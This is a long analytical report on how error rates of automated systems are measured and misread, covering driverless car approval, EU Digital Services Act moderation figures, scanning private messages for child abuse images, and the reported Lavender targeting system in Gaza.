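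A simplified example shows how releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people could save lives. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving, and that they are 10% safer than people now and will be 90% safer in ten years. Releasing them now instead of waiting for the better cars would prevent 400 deaths a year, or 4,000 over the ten years. If experience on the road also helped engineers improve the cars sooner, releasing them early would prevent even more deaths.

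The example assumes that releasing the early cars does not delay the better ones. If crashes turned the public against driverless cars and led to a ban, 3,600 more people would die for each year without the better cars. A delay of about 13 months would cancel the whole benefit of the early release. The example also assumes that companies would keep improving their cars after approval, although a company that has met the standard may have less reason to do so.

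Families for Safe Streets would approve vehicles in stages to reduce the harm from waiting. Cars that are two or four times safer than human drivers could operate in supervised pilot programs before they become ten times safer. This would save some lives earlier and let new companies gain experience, but pilot programs are small, and cars that are only 10% safer would still not qualify.

Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) compares the human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. But if the only available seat belt were slightly better than none, banning it would not save anyone. The comparison supports a high standard only if that standard leads companies to build better cars sooner. The British government instead expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

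A stronger reply to RAND's argument is that an approver cannot easily tell which cars are slightly safer than people. At the injury rate in Waymo's benchmark, a company whose cars were 10% safer would have to drive about 200 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all, while a company whose cars were ten times safer would need fewer than two million. A pilot could cover two million miles, but 200 million would require a large commercial service, so regulators would have to approve the slightly safer cars before knowing whether they save lives.

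## Automated content removal under the EU Digital Services Act

A social media company in the European Union can let software delete posts without permission from any authority. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, instead requires platforms to publish figures, hear complaints and reduce risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that platforms may automate moderation but must be open about how they use automation and how accurate it is (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*).

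### What the Act requires

Two parts of the Act roughly correspond to the two standards. The first, Article 15, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so every six months and give separate figures for each official EU language. Without separate figures, a system that works well in German but badly in Maltese could still have a low average error rate.

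The error rates that platforms report under Article 15 are per-decision measures, but the article sets no limit on them. A platform that reports a 30% error rate meets the reporting duty as fully as one that reports 1%.

Articles 34 and 35 require only the largest platforms and search engines to assess each year the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and restrictions on free speech, and to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the companies must publish the results, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The board of national regulators stresses that these duties concern a platform's design and large-scale effects rather than individual posts, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.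 The duties resemble a population-outcome standard, but the Act does not define an acceptable level of harm or require a comparison with a platform that moderates differently.

Both kinds of error affect people's rights. A false positive restricts someone's speech by removing a post that broke no rule, while a false negative leaves up a post that may threaten or defraud people. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, therefore argue that platforms should report precision, which reflects the restriction of speech, and recall, which reflects the protection of users. They reject plain accuracy because a system that removes nothing is highly accurate when few posts break the rules. Their argument concerns public posts, not the scanning of private messages.

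### TikTok's figures for July to December 2025

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, and software handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, Social Media Today reports. TikTok stated that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If that rate applies to removals, then:

112 million × 0.938 ≈ 105 million automated removals

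105 million × (1 − 0.976) ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals

That is about one wrongful removal for every 70 of TikTok's 178 million monthly users in the EU. An error rate of 2.4% would be excellent in most areas of medicine, but TikTok makes so many decisions that the errors still add up to millions.

The harm from those errors is harder to judge. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* lists videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments among the 112 million items. A seller can lose money when a product listing is removed, but losing a comment is usually a small annoyance.

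Applying a population-outcome standard also requires estimating what would happen without the software. Social Media Today reports that in the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, and had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Without automation, each moderator would have had to make about 26,000 more removals in six months, or roughly 200 per working day. Moderators would also have had to review posts that break no rules. TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos people upload worldwide, so at that rate a moderator would have to check some 40,000 items a day to find 200 to remove. The realistic alternative to automated removal is therefore to leave many posts up until someone reports them.

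### Who decides that a removal was correct

In its published sentence, TikTok does not say who confirmed the decisions. If trained reviewers checked a random sample of removals, 97.6% is a valid estimate of precision. If TikTok counted a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully appealed, precision could be much lower. Suppose 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, but only 20 of the affected users appeal and win. Counting only successful appeals as errors gives an accuracy of 98%, although precision is 90%.

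In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) measured the accuracy of its automated systems by the outcomes of user appeals, which it called "the relevant measure", and reported a figure of about 94%. For its next report, TikTok included a broader range of enforcement actions and counted the share of decisions that it upheld or maintained, which was 98.6%. The change of definition alone could explain why the apparent error rate fell from about 6% to 1.4%.

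TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million pieces of content. In the second half, removals quadrupled and the error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. TikTok had started to count comments, and the EU had introduced a standard reporting form, so these numbers do not show whether the software got worse. A regulator setting a 1% limit would first have to decide which of TikTok's definitions to use.

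### The posts that software misses

Precision depends only on the posts that a system removes. Suppose two systems on different platforms each remove 1,000 posts, 976 of them correctly, so both have a precision of 97.6%. If the first platform had 1,000 rule-breaking posts and the second had 100,000, the first system's recall is 97.6% and the second's is below 1%.

The standard reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated removals. The largest platforms first used the form for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results from eight of them.

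The three measures together also imply a base rate. Misses make up b × (1 − recall) of all decisions. Correct removals make up b × recall, and each comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrongful ones. The overall error rate is therefore:

1 − accuracy = b × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For TikTok, this gives b = 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%. The last column of the table lists b for every platform.

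| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
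| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Software can have high accuracy even when it misses many rule-breaking items. YouTube's software missed 99.85% of them and was still 98.9% accurate, the same accuracy it would have had if it had removed nothing. Facebook's software missed almost half of the rule-breaking items on its platform, but its accuracy rounds to 100%.

The platforms also seem to have tested their software on very different material. The figures for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube fit a sample of ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's figures fit a collection in which nearly everything breaks them, so its 93.8% is probably not the share of all rule-breaking posts that its software catches. That number also exactly matches the share of violating content that TikTok says it handled automatically, though this could be a coincidence. If TikTok did report that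 share as recall, the figure leaves out the violating content that TikTok never found.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, since a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat and other platforms may have averaged figures from several systems, which would make the implied shares unreliable. A reader cannot conclude that TikTok's software is better than Facebook's by comparing their recall.

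Measuring recall accurately requires labelling many posts, because rule-breaking posts are rare. If 1% of posts break the rules, reviewers who label 1,000 random posts will find about ten violations. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which a platform groups posts by its software's score and checks a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Suppose a tenth of all posts score high, and 9.1% of those break the rules, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Labelling 500 posts from each group would find about 46 violations instead of ten. The platform then weights each group by its size to estimate the total. The estimate can still be uncertain, because each violation found among the low-scoring posts represents many in posts that nobody labelled.

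### Prevalence, the share of views that land on rule-breaking posts

Some platforms also measure what their users actually see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its measure prevalence, and YouTube calls its version the violative view rate:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views

To estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, a company draws a random sample of views, and reviewers check whether the content broke the rules. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views. YouTube estimated this share at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

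This measure is closer to a population outcome than precision or recall, because it includes exposure and the effect of everything the company does, such as showing doubtful posts to fewer people. It also covers posts that the software missed. But by the sample-size formula for rare events used for the breast screening trial, a company has to sample about 314,000 views in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.09%.

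Prevalence leaves out wrongful removals, because nobody can view a post that has been removed. A company can therefore improve its prevalence figure while removing more permitted posts. Suppose people publish ten million posts a day, 1% of them break the rules, and every post gets the same number of views. The company then lowers its removal threshold.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
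| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 89% | 49% |
| Prevalence | 0.20% | 0.05% |

Prevalence falls by three-quarters while wrongful removals rise tenfold. The company removes about six more permitted posts for each additional rule-breaking post it catches. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed violation is relative to a wrongful removal, which should differ by type of content. Most people would accept six wrongful removals to take down one credible threat of violence, but not to take down one mild insult.

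### Meta's change of thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. The systems would search mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would usually wait for a user to report the post. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

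The change is a rough natural experiment. According to Meta's figures, mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Both kinds of error therefore moved in the direction expected from a higher threshold.

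A person who looks at 10,000 posts would see nine violent or graphic ones instead of six or seven. That is a small change for one person, but Facebook has about two billion daily users. If each of them looks at 100 posts a day, such content would get 40 to 60 million more views daily.

The fall in mistakes overstates how much Meta's accuracy improved. Meta gave a percentage without the number of mistakes behind it. Its removals worldwide also fell by about a third over the same period, which would reduce wrongful removals by about a third even with no improvement in accuracy. If American removals fell by the same proportion, the share of removals that were wrong fell by only about a quarter, for example from 15% to 11%.

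The prevalence figures have a different weakness, which is that they depend on Meta's rules. Meta relaxed some of these in the same month, including those on hateful conduct, and posts that no longer break a rule no longer count towards prevalence, however much they upset people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted that the changes could leave hundreds of millions more harmful posts online each year, assuming that Meta would stop looking for such posts itself. Prevalence also gives little weight to posts that few people see, although a cruel post about a teenager may do serious harm even if only 20 classmates see it.

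Meta attributed part of the rise in prevalence to people sharing more of this content, but without a comparison group nobody can check how large that part was. The company could have measured this by raising the threshold for a random half of posts and judging both halves by the same rules.

### Appeals as evidence

The Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved.

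Neither figure is an error rate. The 50 million is a count, and it leaves out people who were wronged but did not appeal. For comparison, the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630 million moderation decisions with the Commission in six months. The 52% covers only the few users who went to an outside body, either directly or after the platform had rejected their complaint. Their cases were probably unusually strong or unusually difficult, so the figure does not imply that half of all removals are wrong.

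The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal, so a platform that makes appealing difficult will have fewer reversals and look more accurate. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

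Appeals are more useful as a lower limit on the error rate. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The share in the previous quarter was 4.4%, based on figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Both shares are about twice the 2.4% error rate that TikTok reported for automated decisions in the EU, even though they exclude mistakes that nobody corrected. They are worldwide figures and cover only videos, so they don't disprove the EU rate, but they are a reason to ask how TikTok calculated it.

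A sudden change in the number of successful appeals can also signal a problem. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many more, because some groups of users are much more likely to appeal than others.

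Appeal figures contain even less information about illegal posts that the platform missed. Someone who reports a post as illegal can complain if the platform leaves it up, but a post that nobody reported never appears in these figures.

### The argument over what platforms should publish

Davy argues that the Act mostly demands the wrong measures. While preparing the Act in 2020, the Commission sent companies a questionnaire asking which figures they already published voluntarily, and the figures the Act requires closely resemble those. Companies mostly published counts of removals and appeals. A few, including Facebook, have also published prevalence, but platforms have generally kept their estimates of precision and recall private. Davy regards Article 15's "indicators of accuracy" as the one exception, but considers what platforms have published under it "essentially meaningless".

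The standard form answers part of this criticism because it specifically requires precision and recall. But it covers only automated decisions, so platforms need not report how often their human moderators are wrong. They also need not report prevalence. Platforms can choose which posts to test and who decides the right answer, as long as they explain their choice of indicators. This freedom probably explains why the implied base rates in the table range from about 1% to 96%.

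In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish such measures. Facebook replied that ambiguous posts would complicate them, which is the platforms' main objection. The objection has some merit, because two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and precision then depends on whom the company asks. But Davy points out that Facebook already used these measures internally. Doctors also disagree about photographs of the retina, so the IDx-DR trial used a majority vote of three experts. A platform could do the same and publish how often its reviewers disagree.

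Poor reporting is a more immediate obstacle. The European Commission expected the new form to make platforms easier to compare and to expose mismatches between their reports and its public database of individual decisions, according to its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues found many mismatches. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contains 169 million. For YouTube, excluding ads, the numbers are 30 million and 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

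Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official languages. X gave them for seven, and Pinterest for none. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language. Trujillo and colleagues propose that the Commission check reports automatically before publication and define terms such as "automated" more precisely. Automatic checks could catch impossible combinations like Snapchat's, but not a recall figure that a platform calculated from the wrong posts. To catch that error, an auditor would have to sample posts and have independent reviewers label them.

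### Risk assessments without a benchmark

The yearly risk assessments could fill some of these gaps, because Articles 34 and 35 concern effects on society and let the platform choose its evidence. So far, the assessments contain little measurement. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, examined TikTok's assessment of risks to elections and found no benchmark for deciding when a risk has been successfully reduced. The assessment describes labels for unverified claims but omits how many posts received one and how the labels affected users. It also contains no data on how well TikTok enforces its ban on political advertising.

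In July, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the regulators' second joint report on the risks from large platforms, which treats the system of risk management as a key safeguard for children. To test that claim, regulators could ask each platform how prevalent harmful content was in a sample of what children viewed, and what share of its removals from children's accounts were correct. They would need both figures for the same months, because a platform can change its removal threshold to improve one while making the other worse.

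## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Some companies also scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse and for adults who approach children for sex. So few messages involve either that even a very accurate classifier can raise hundreds of false alarms for each real case it finds. EU lawmakers have argued about a permanent law on this scanning since 2022, and the temporary law that permitted it lapsed for more than three months in 2026.

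### The law as of December 2026

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of private messages, but a temporary 2021 law let email and messaging companies voluntarily scan them for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the law expired on April 3. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*).

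The EU adopted a replacement in July, valid until April 3, 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The software must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", and a person must confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their false positives every year. This per-decision standard sets no numerical limit on errors, and it is one-sided because companies don't have to publish how much abuse their software misses.

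The permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the European Commission's original proposal included encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally excluded them. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known images, and to require prior approval.

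National ambassadors discussed the law on December 2, and the next round of talks is due on December 8. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, writes that it is far from certain the negotiators will finish then. According to Reuter, the German bar association warns that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from voluntary scanning.

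### Three detection tasks

Matching known images is the easiest task because the software only has to establish that two pictures are the same. It reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that people have already confirmed as abuse. Some kinds of hash still match after someone crops or resizes the picture.

To recognise a new abuse image, a classifier has to determine whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child, which people can also find difficult. Grooming is even harder to detect because it depends on the adult's intent. Software scores a conversation on features such as the age difference between the participants, but a groomer's early messages may look like a friendly relative's.

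The accuracy figures below come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its second evaluation of the 2021 law.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | At most 1 false positive in 50 billion | Tests of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, cited from testimony to the US Congress in 2019 |
| New images | 99% precision, or a 0.1% false positive rate | A 2021 announcement by the developer, Thorn |
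| Grooming | 87% of flagged cases confirmed | Human moderators at Yubo, a social app |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the software flags, or one minus specificity. The rates for known and new images differ by a factor of 50 million. Yubo's 87% is a precision, so it cannot be compared with either rate. For known images and grooming, companies have also published the share of flags that human reviewers rejected, and these shares differ by much less. In 2024, reviewers rejected 0.5% of flags from Google's matching software (10 of 1,834 items) and 13% of Yubo's flags.

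Google's ten errors suggest that the PhotoDNA figure leaves out some kinds of error. At a rate of one in 50 billion, Google would have to scan 500 billion innocent items to expect ten accidental matches. Google may use other matching tools with higher error rates, or someone may have put harmless pictures into a database.

The Commission treats Thorn's two figures as equivalent, but they are equivalent only at a particular base rate. With b as the base rate:

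precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (b × sensitivity) ÷ [(1 − b) × false positive rate]

0.99 ÷ 0.01 = (b × sensitivity) ÷ [(1 − b) × 0.001]

Both figures can be true only of a collection in which at least one picture in eleven shows abuse (b = 9%), and that minimum assumes the classifier catches every abuse image. Abuse images are far rarer in private messages. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000, or 0.00027%, as abuse material.

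### A billion images a day

Suppose people send one billion images a day through a messaging service. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% checks them all and catches 80% of the abuse images. The last column of the table uses a base rate of three in a million, close to the share that Microsoft identified.

| Base rate | 10% | 0.1% | 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | 100 million | 1 million | 3,000 |
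| Correct flags | 80 million | 800,000 | 2,400 |
| False alarms | 900,000 | 999,000 | 1 million |
| Precision | 98.9% | 44% | 0.24% |

In the last column, the classifier classifies 99.9% of images correctly, yet only about one in 420 of its flags is correct. The real base rate is uncertain because Microsoft could count only what its software found. Even if the rate were ten times as high, precision would be only 2.3%.

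### Matching, repeated flags and human review

The service can find most of the cases with hardly any false alarms by first matching images against a database of known abuse material. At PhotoDNA's stated error rate, it would have one false match every 50 days. If 2,700 of the 3,000 daily abuse images were already in the database, matching could find nearly all of those 2,700.

This makes the classifier look worse, however, because only 300 images are left for it to find. It would flag 240 of them and raise a million false alarms, more than 4,000 for each new image it finds. Those 240 may still be the most important images, since a new image can show a child who is being abused now.

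The company could instead run the classifier only on accounts that have already had a match. Suppose these accounts send 100,000 other images a day, including 100 of the 300 new abuse images. The classifier would flag 80 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be 44%. But it would miss every new image from accounts without a match. Targeted searches of suspects, which the Parliament prefers, also raise the base rate but protect only children whose abusers have already attracted suspicion.

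Another option is to act only after the classifier has flagged several of a person's images. An innocent person who sends ten images a day sends 300 a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.3 of them on average.

| Flags required in a month | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 million |
| 2 | 3.7 million |
| 3 | 360,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 |

These numbers assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A parent who sends ten pictures of a toddler in the bath may get ten false flags. The rule also lets more offenders through. Someone who sends five abuse images in a month has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five correct flags, and someone who sends four cannot get five.

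Human review removes far more errors. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 1% of the false ones. The company would then report 2,280 abuse images a day and 10,000 innocent ones. If a second, independent reviewer also had to agree, it would report 2,166 abuse images and about 100 innocent ones, so 96% of its reports would be correct. But reviewers would still look at a million innocent private pictures every day.

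### Why police figures are not false positive rates

Most reports reach European police through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that collects them from companies. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were criminally relevant under German law, according to a government press release (BMI, BKA and UBSKM 2025). According to a Bundestag paper, 89,336 reports were criminally relevant in 2023, about half of that year's total.

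Other countries publish less comparable figures. Danish police received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases in 2024. Ireland told the Commission how many reports it received, but not what share were relevant.

The German figure of 48% is a share of reports, while a false positive rate is a share of all the innocent messages scanned. This is the main reason opponents of scanning would be wrong to read it as an error rate. If companies scanned ten billion German items in a year and all 99,375 irrelevant reports came from wrong flags, the false positive rate would be about 0.001%, even though nearly half of the reports were useless.

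The German figures don't measure the software's precision either. Many reports concern social media or gaming platforms, and only 36% of the 2024 reports about the EU came from chat, messaging or email services. Company staff may already have removed some false alarms. A correct match can also be irrelevant to the police, because the law differs between countries. Sweden, for example, told the Commission that some reports describe nothing illegal there.

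The police figures also do not show false alarms on the scale of the worked example. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, Microsoft would have wrongly flagged 9.6 million items in 2024, but it identified only 26,000 in total. Companies avoid so many false alarms largely by relying on matching. False alarms could become a problem if companies searched all messages for new images and grooming, as some governments want to allow.

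### The costs of stopping and of scanning

If companies stop scanning, some children may remain with their abusers because nobody reports the images. The number of reports about the EU that NCMEC received from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes a global fall in reports partly to companies that introduced end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations before the law lapsed in 2026. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the BKA said that 75% of leads in Germany allow police to identify a suspect. Scanning also helps victims whom police identified long ago, because companies can remove images that would otherwise keep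 circulating.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the worked example, the classifier raises about 420 false alarms for each abuse image it finds, so one find would have to outweigh 420 mistakes for scanning to do more good than harm. Many people would accept this if each mistake meant that a reviewer glanced at a holiday photo, but almost nobody would if each one led to a police search. People can also lose their accounts because of a mistake. Meta restored about 11,600 items in the EU after appeals in 2023, and 1,800 in 2024.

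Many critics object to the scanning itself, however accurate it is. The expected-harm formula leaves out this objection because it assigns no damage to correct decisions, and even a perfect classifier would examine everyone's messages. Lawmakers acknowledged in the 2026 law that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German bar association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

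This objection is stronger against detecting grooming than against matching known images. Matching reveals nothing about a picture that isn't in the database, whereas software that looks for grooming has to analyse what people write to each other.

### Children identified and offenders convicted

The 2021 law required countries to report how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. These outcomes matter most, but the countries counted them in very different ways.

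| 2024 | Reports received | Children identified | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | 334 |
| Germany | 205,728 | 19,344 | not available |
| Ireland | 13,334 | 73 | 72 charges and summonses |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | 14 |

Germany's count of identified children includes victims of abuse that had nothing to do with the internet, while Austria's includes only children identified through NCMEC reports. The two counts are therefore not comparable, although Germany's is nearly 300 times as high per report. Germany accounts for 86% of the EU total of 22,473 identified children. Sweden's 14 convictions all resulted from NCMEC reports, but most countries could not separate such cases from others. Convictions may also come years after the report.

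Messaging reports fell by 59% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of children identified fell by only 4%. These figures do not show that the missing reports were useless, because the German figures dominate the total and NCMEC's reports about Germany rose by 14%. The lapse of the law in 2026 does not provide a clean natural experiment either, since four of the largest companies said they would continue scanning.

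The European Commission concludes that the data are insufficient to say definitively whether the law was proportionate, but that "there are no indications" that it was not. Breyer objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that the evaluation fails to link scanning to convictions. The objection is fair, because data this poor would probably not show that the law was disproportionate even if it was. But the data don't show that scanning fails either, and the Austrian and Swedish figures suggest that it helps police find at least some children.

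An approval test could not rely on these outcome figures, but a regulator could still set a separate error limit for each detection task. If the software scanned three million innocent images without a false alarm, the regulator could conclude by the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of about 71%. The regulator would also need to test how many abuse images the software misses, using images that police already hold.

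To measure outcomes, companies could label each report with the method that produced it, and police could record whether the report led them to a child they did not already know about. Comparing the three tasks would then show, for example, whether scanning for grooming finds enough children to justify analysing everyone's conversations. Police would still need to estimate how many of those children they would have found anyway.

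According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies must publish their next figures on hits and false positives by February 1, 2027, and the Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028. If the negotiators keep to their timetable, they will settle the permanent rules before either is published.

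## Military targeting: the Lavender reports and weapons approval

A reviewer can clear a private photograph that software wrongly flags before anyone calls the police, but nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike. In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza for bombing, after a check showed that about one in ten of its choices was wrong. The Israeli military denies using the system this way.

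### What +972 Magazine's sources said

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. They described a system that learns what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, have in common. It then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. An Israeli intelligence commander's book on such systems suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

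About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged about 90% of them correctly marked, and the army then allowed officers to act on the lists without examining the evidence behind them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. One senior officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

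Other software alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force often bombed the house at night with the family inside. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two.

### The Israeli military's denial

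The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects claims that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says an analyst must identify every target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

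That last denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation given in February 2023, before the war. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024), which cites the presentation, believes the tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

There is therefore good evidence that Israel had a system for scoring people. The evidence about how the army used it after October 2023 is much weaker, because it comes mostly from anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used such tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but that the number of targets struck makes it less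 likely that people examined each one thoroughly. The IDF's statement mainly describes what its rules require, which doesn't show how closely officers followed them. Nobody has independently confirmed the reported figures of 37,000 people, 90% accuracy and 20-second reviews.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If the reports are right that Lavender was "wrong in 10% of cases", the figure could mean two very different things: the share of marked people who were not militants (one minus precision) or the share of civilians whom the system marked (one minus specificity).

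| Meaning of the 10% | Civilians wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| Share of the 37,000 marked people who were not militants | 3,700 |
| Share of 2.26 million civilians whom the system marked | 226,000 |

The second meaning is impossible because it implies six times as many wrongly marked civilians as there were people on the list. Even if the system marked only men, a tenth of Gaza's roughly 600,000 adult men is about 60,000, which is more than the 37,000 people on the list. The officers' account of the sample also fits the first meaning, because the staff checked only people Lavender had marked.

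Those 3,700 people would be only 0.16% of Gaza's civilians, so the same system could have a specificity above 99.8%. A buyer who heard that figure might think the system extremely safe. Even legal scholars confuse the share of non-targets who are marked with the share of marked people who are not targets. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the false positive rate as the rate at which a system marks people who are not targets, but illustrates a high rate with two false positives among ten marked people.

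The estimate of 3,700 wrongly marked people is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, then with sampling error alone, the true number could plausibly be anywhere between about 2,600 and 5,100. The sample could not show how many militants Lavender missed.

A larger doubt is whether everyone the staff counted as correct was a lawful target. +972 Magazine describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. One officer said that the training data included such employees. Under the IDF's own rules, a person is a lawful target only if they belong to an armed group or participate directly in the fighting. If one in ten of the people counted as correct were civilian employees, precision would be 81% and about 7,000 people would have been wrongly marked.

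The training method makes such mistakes hard to detect. Human Rights Watch explains that the tool in the 2023 presentation learned from people already suspected of being militants and from a large unlabelled group. Without a list of confirmed civilians, developers can't calculate how often the system marks a civilian as a militant. To estimate that rate, somebody has to investigate individual people, as the staff reportedly did for the sample.

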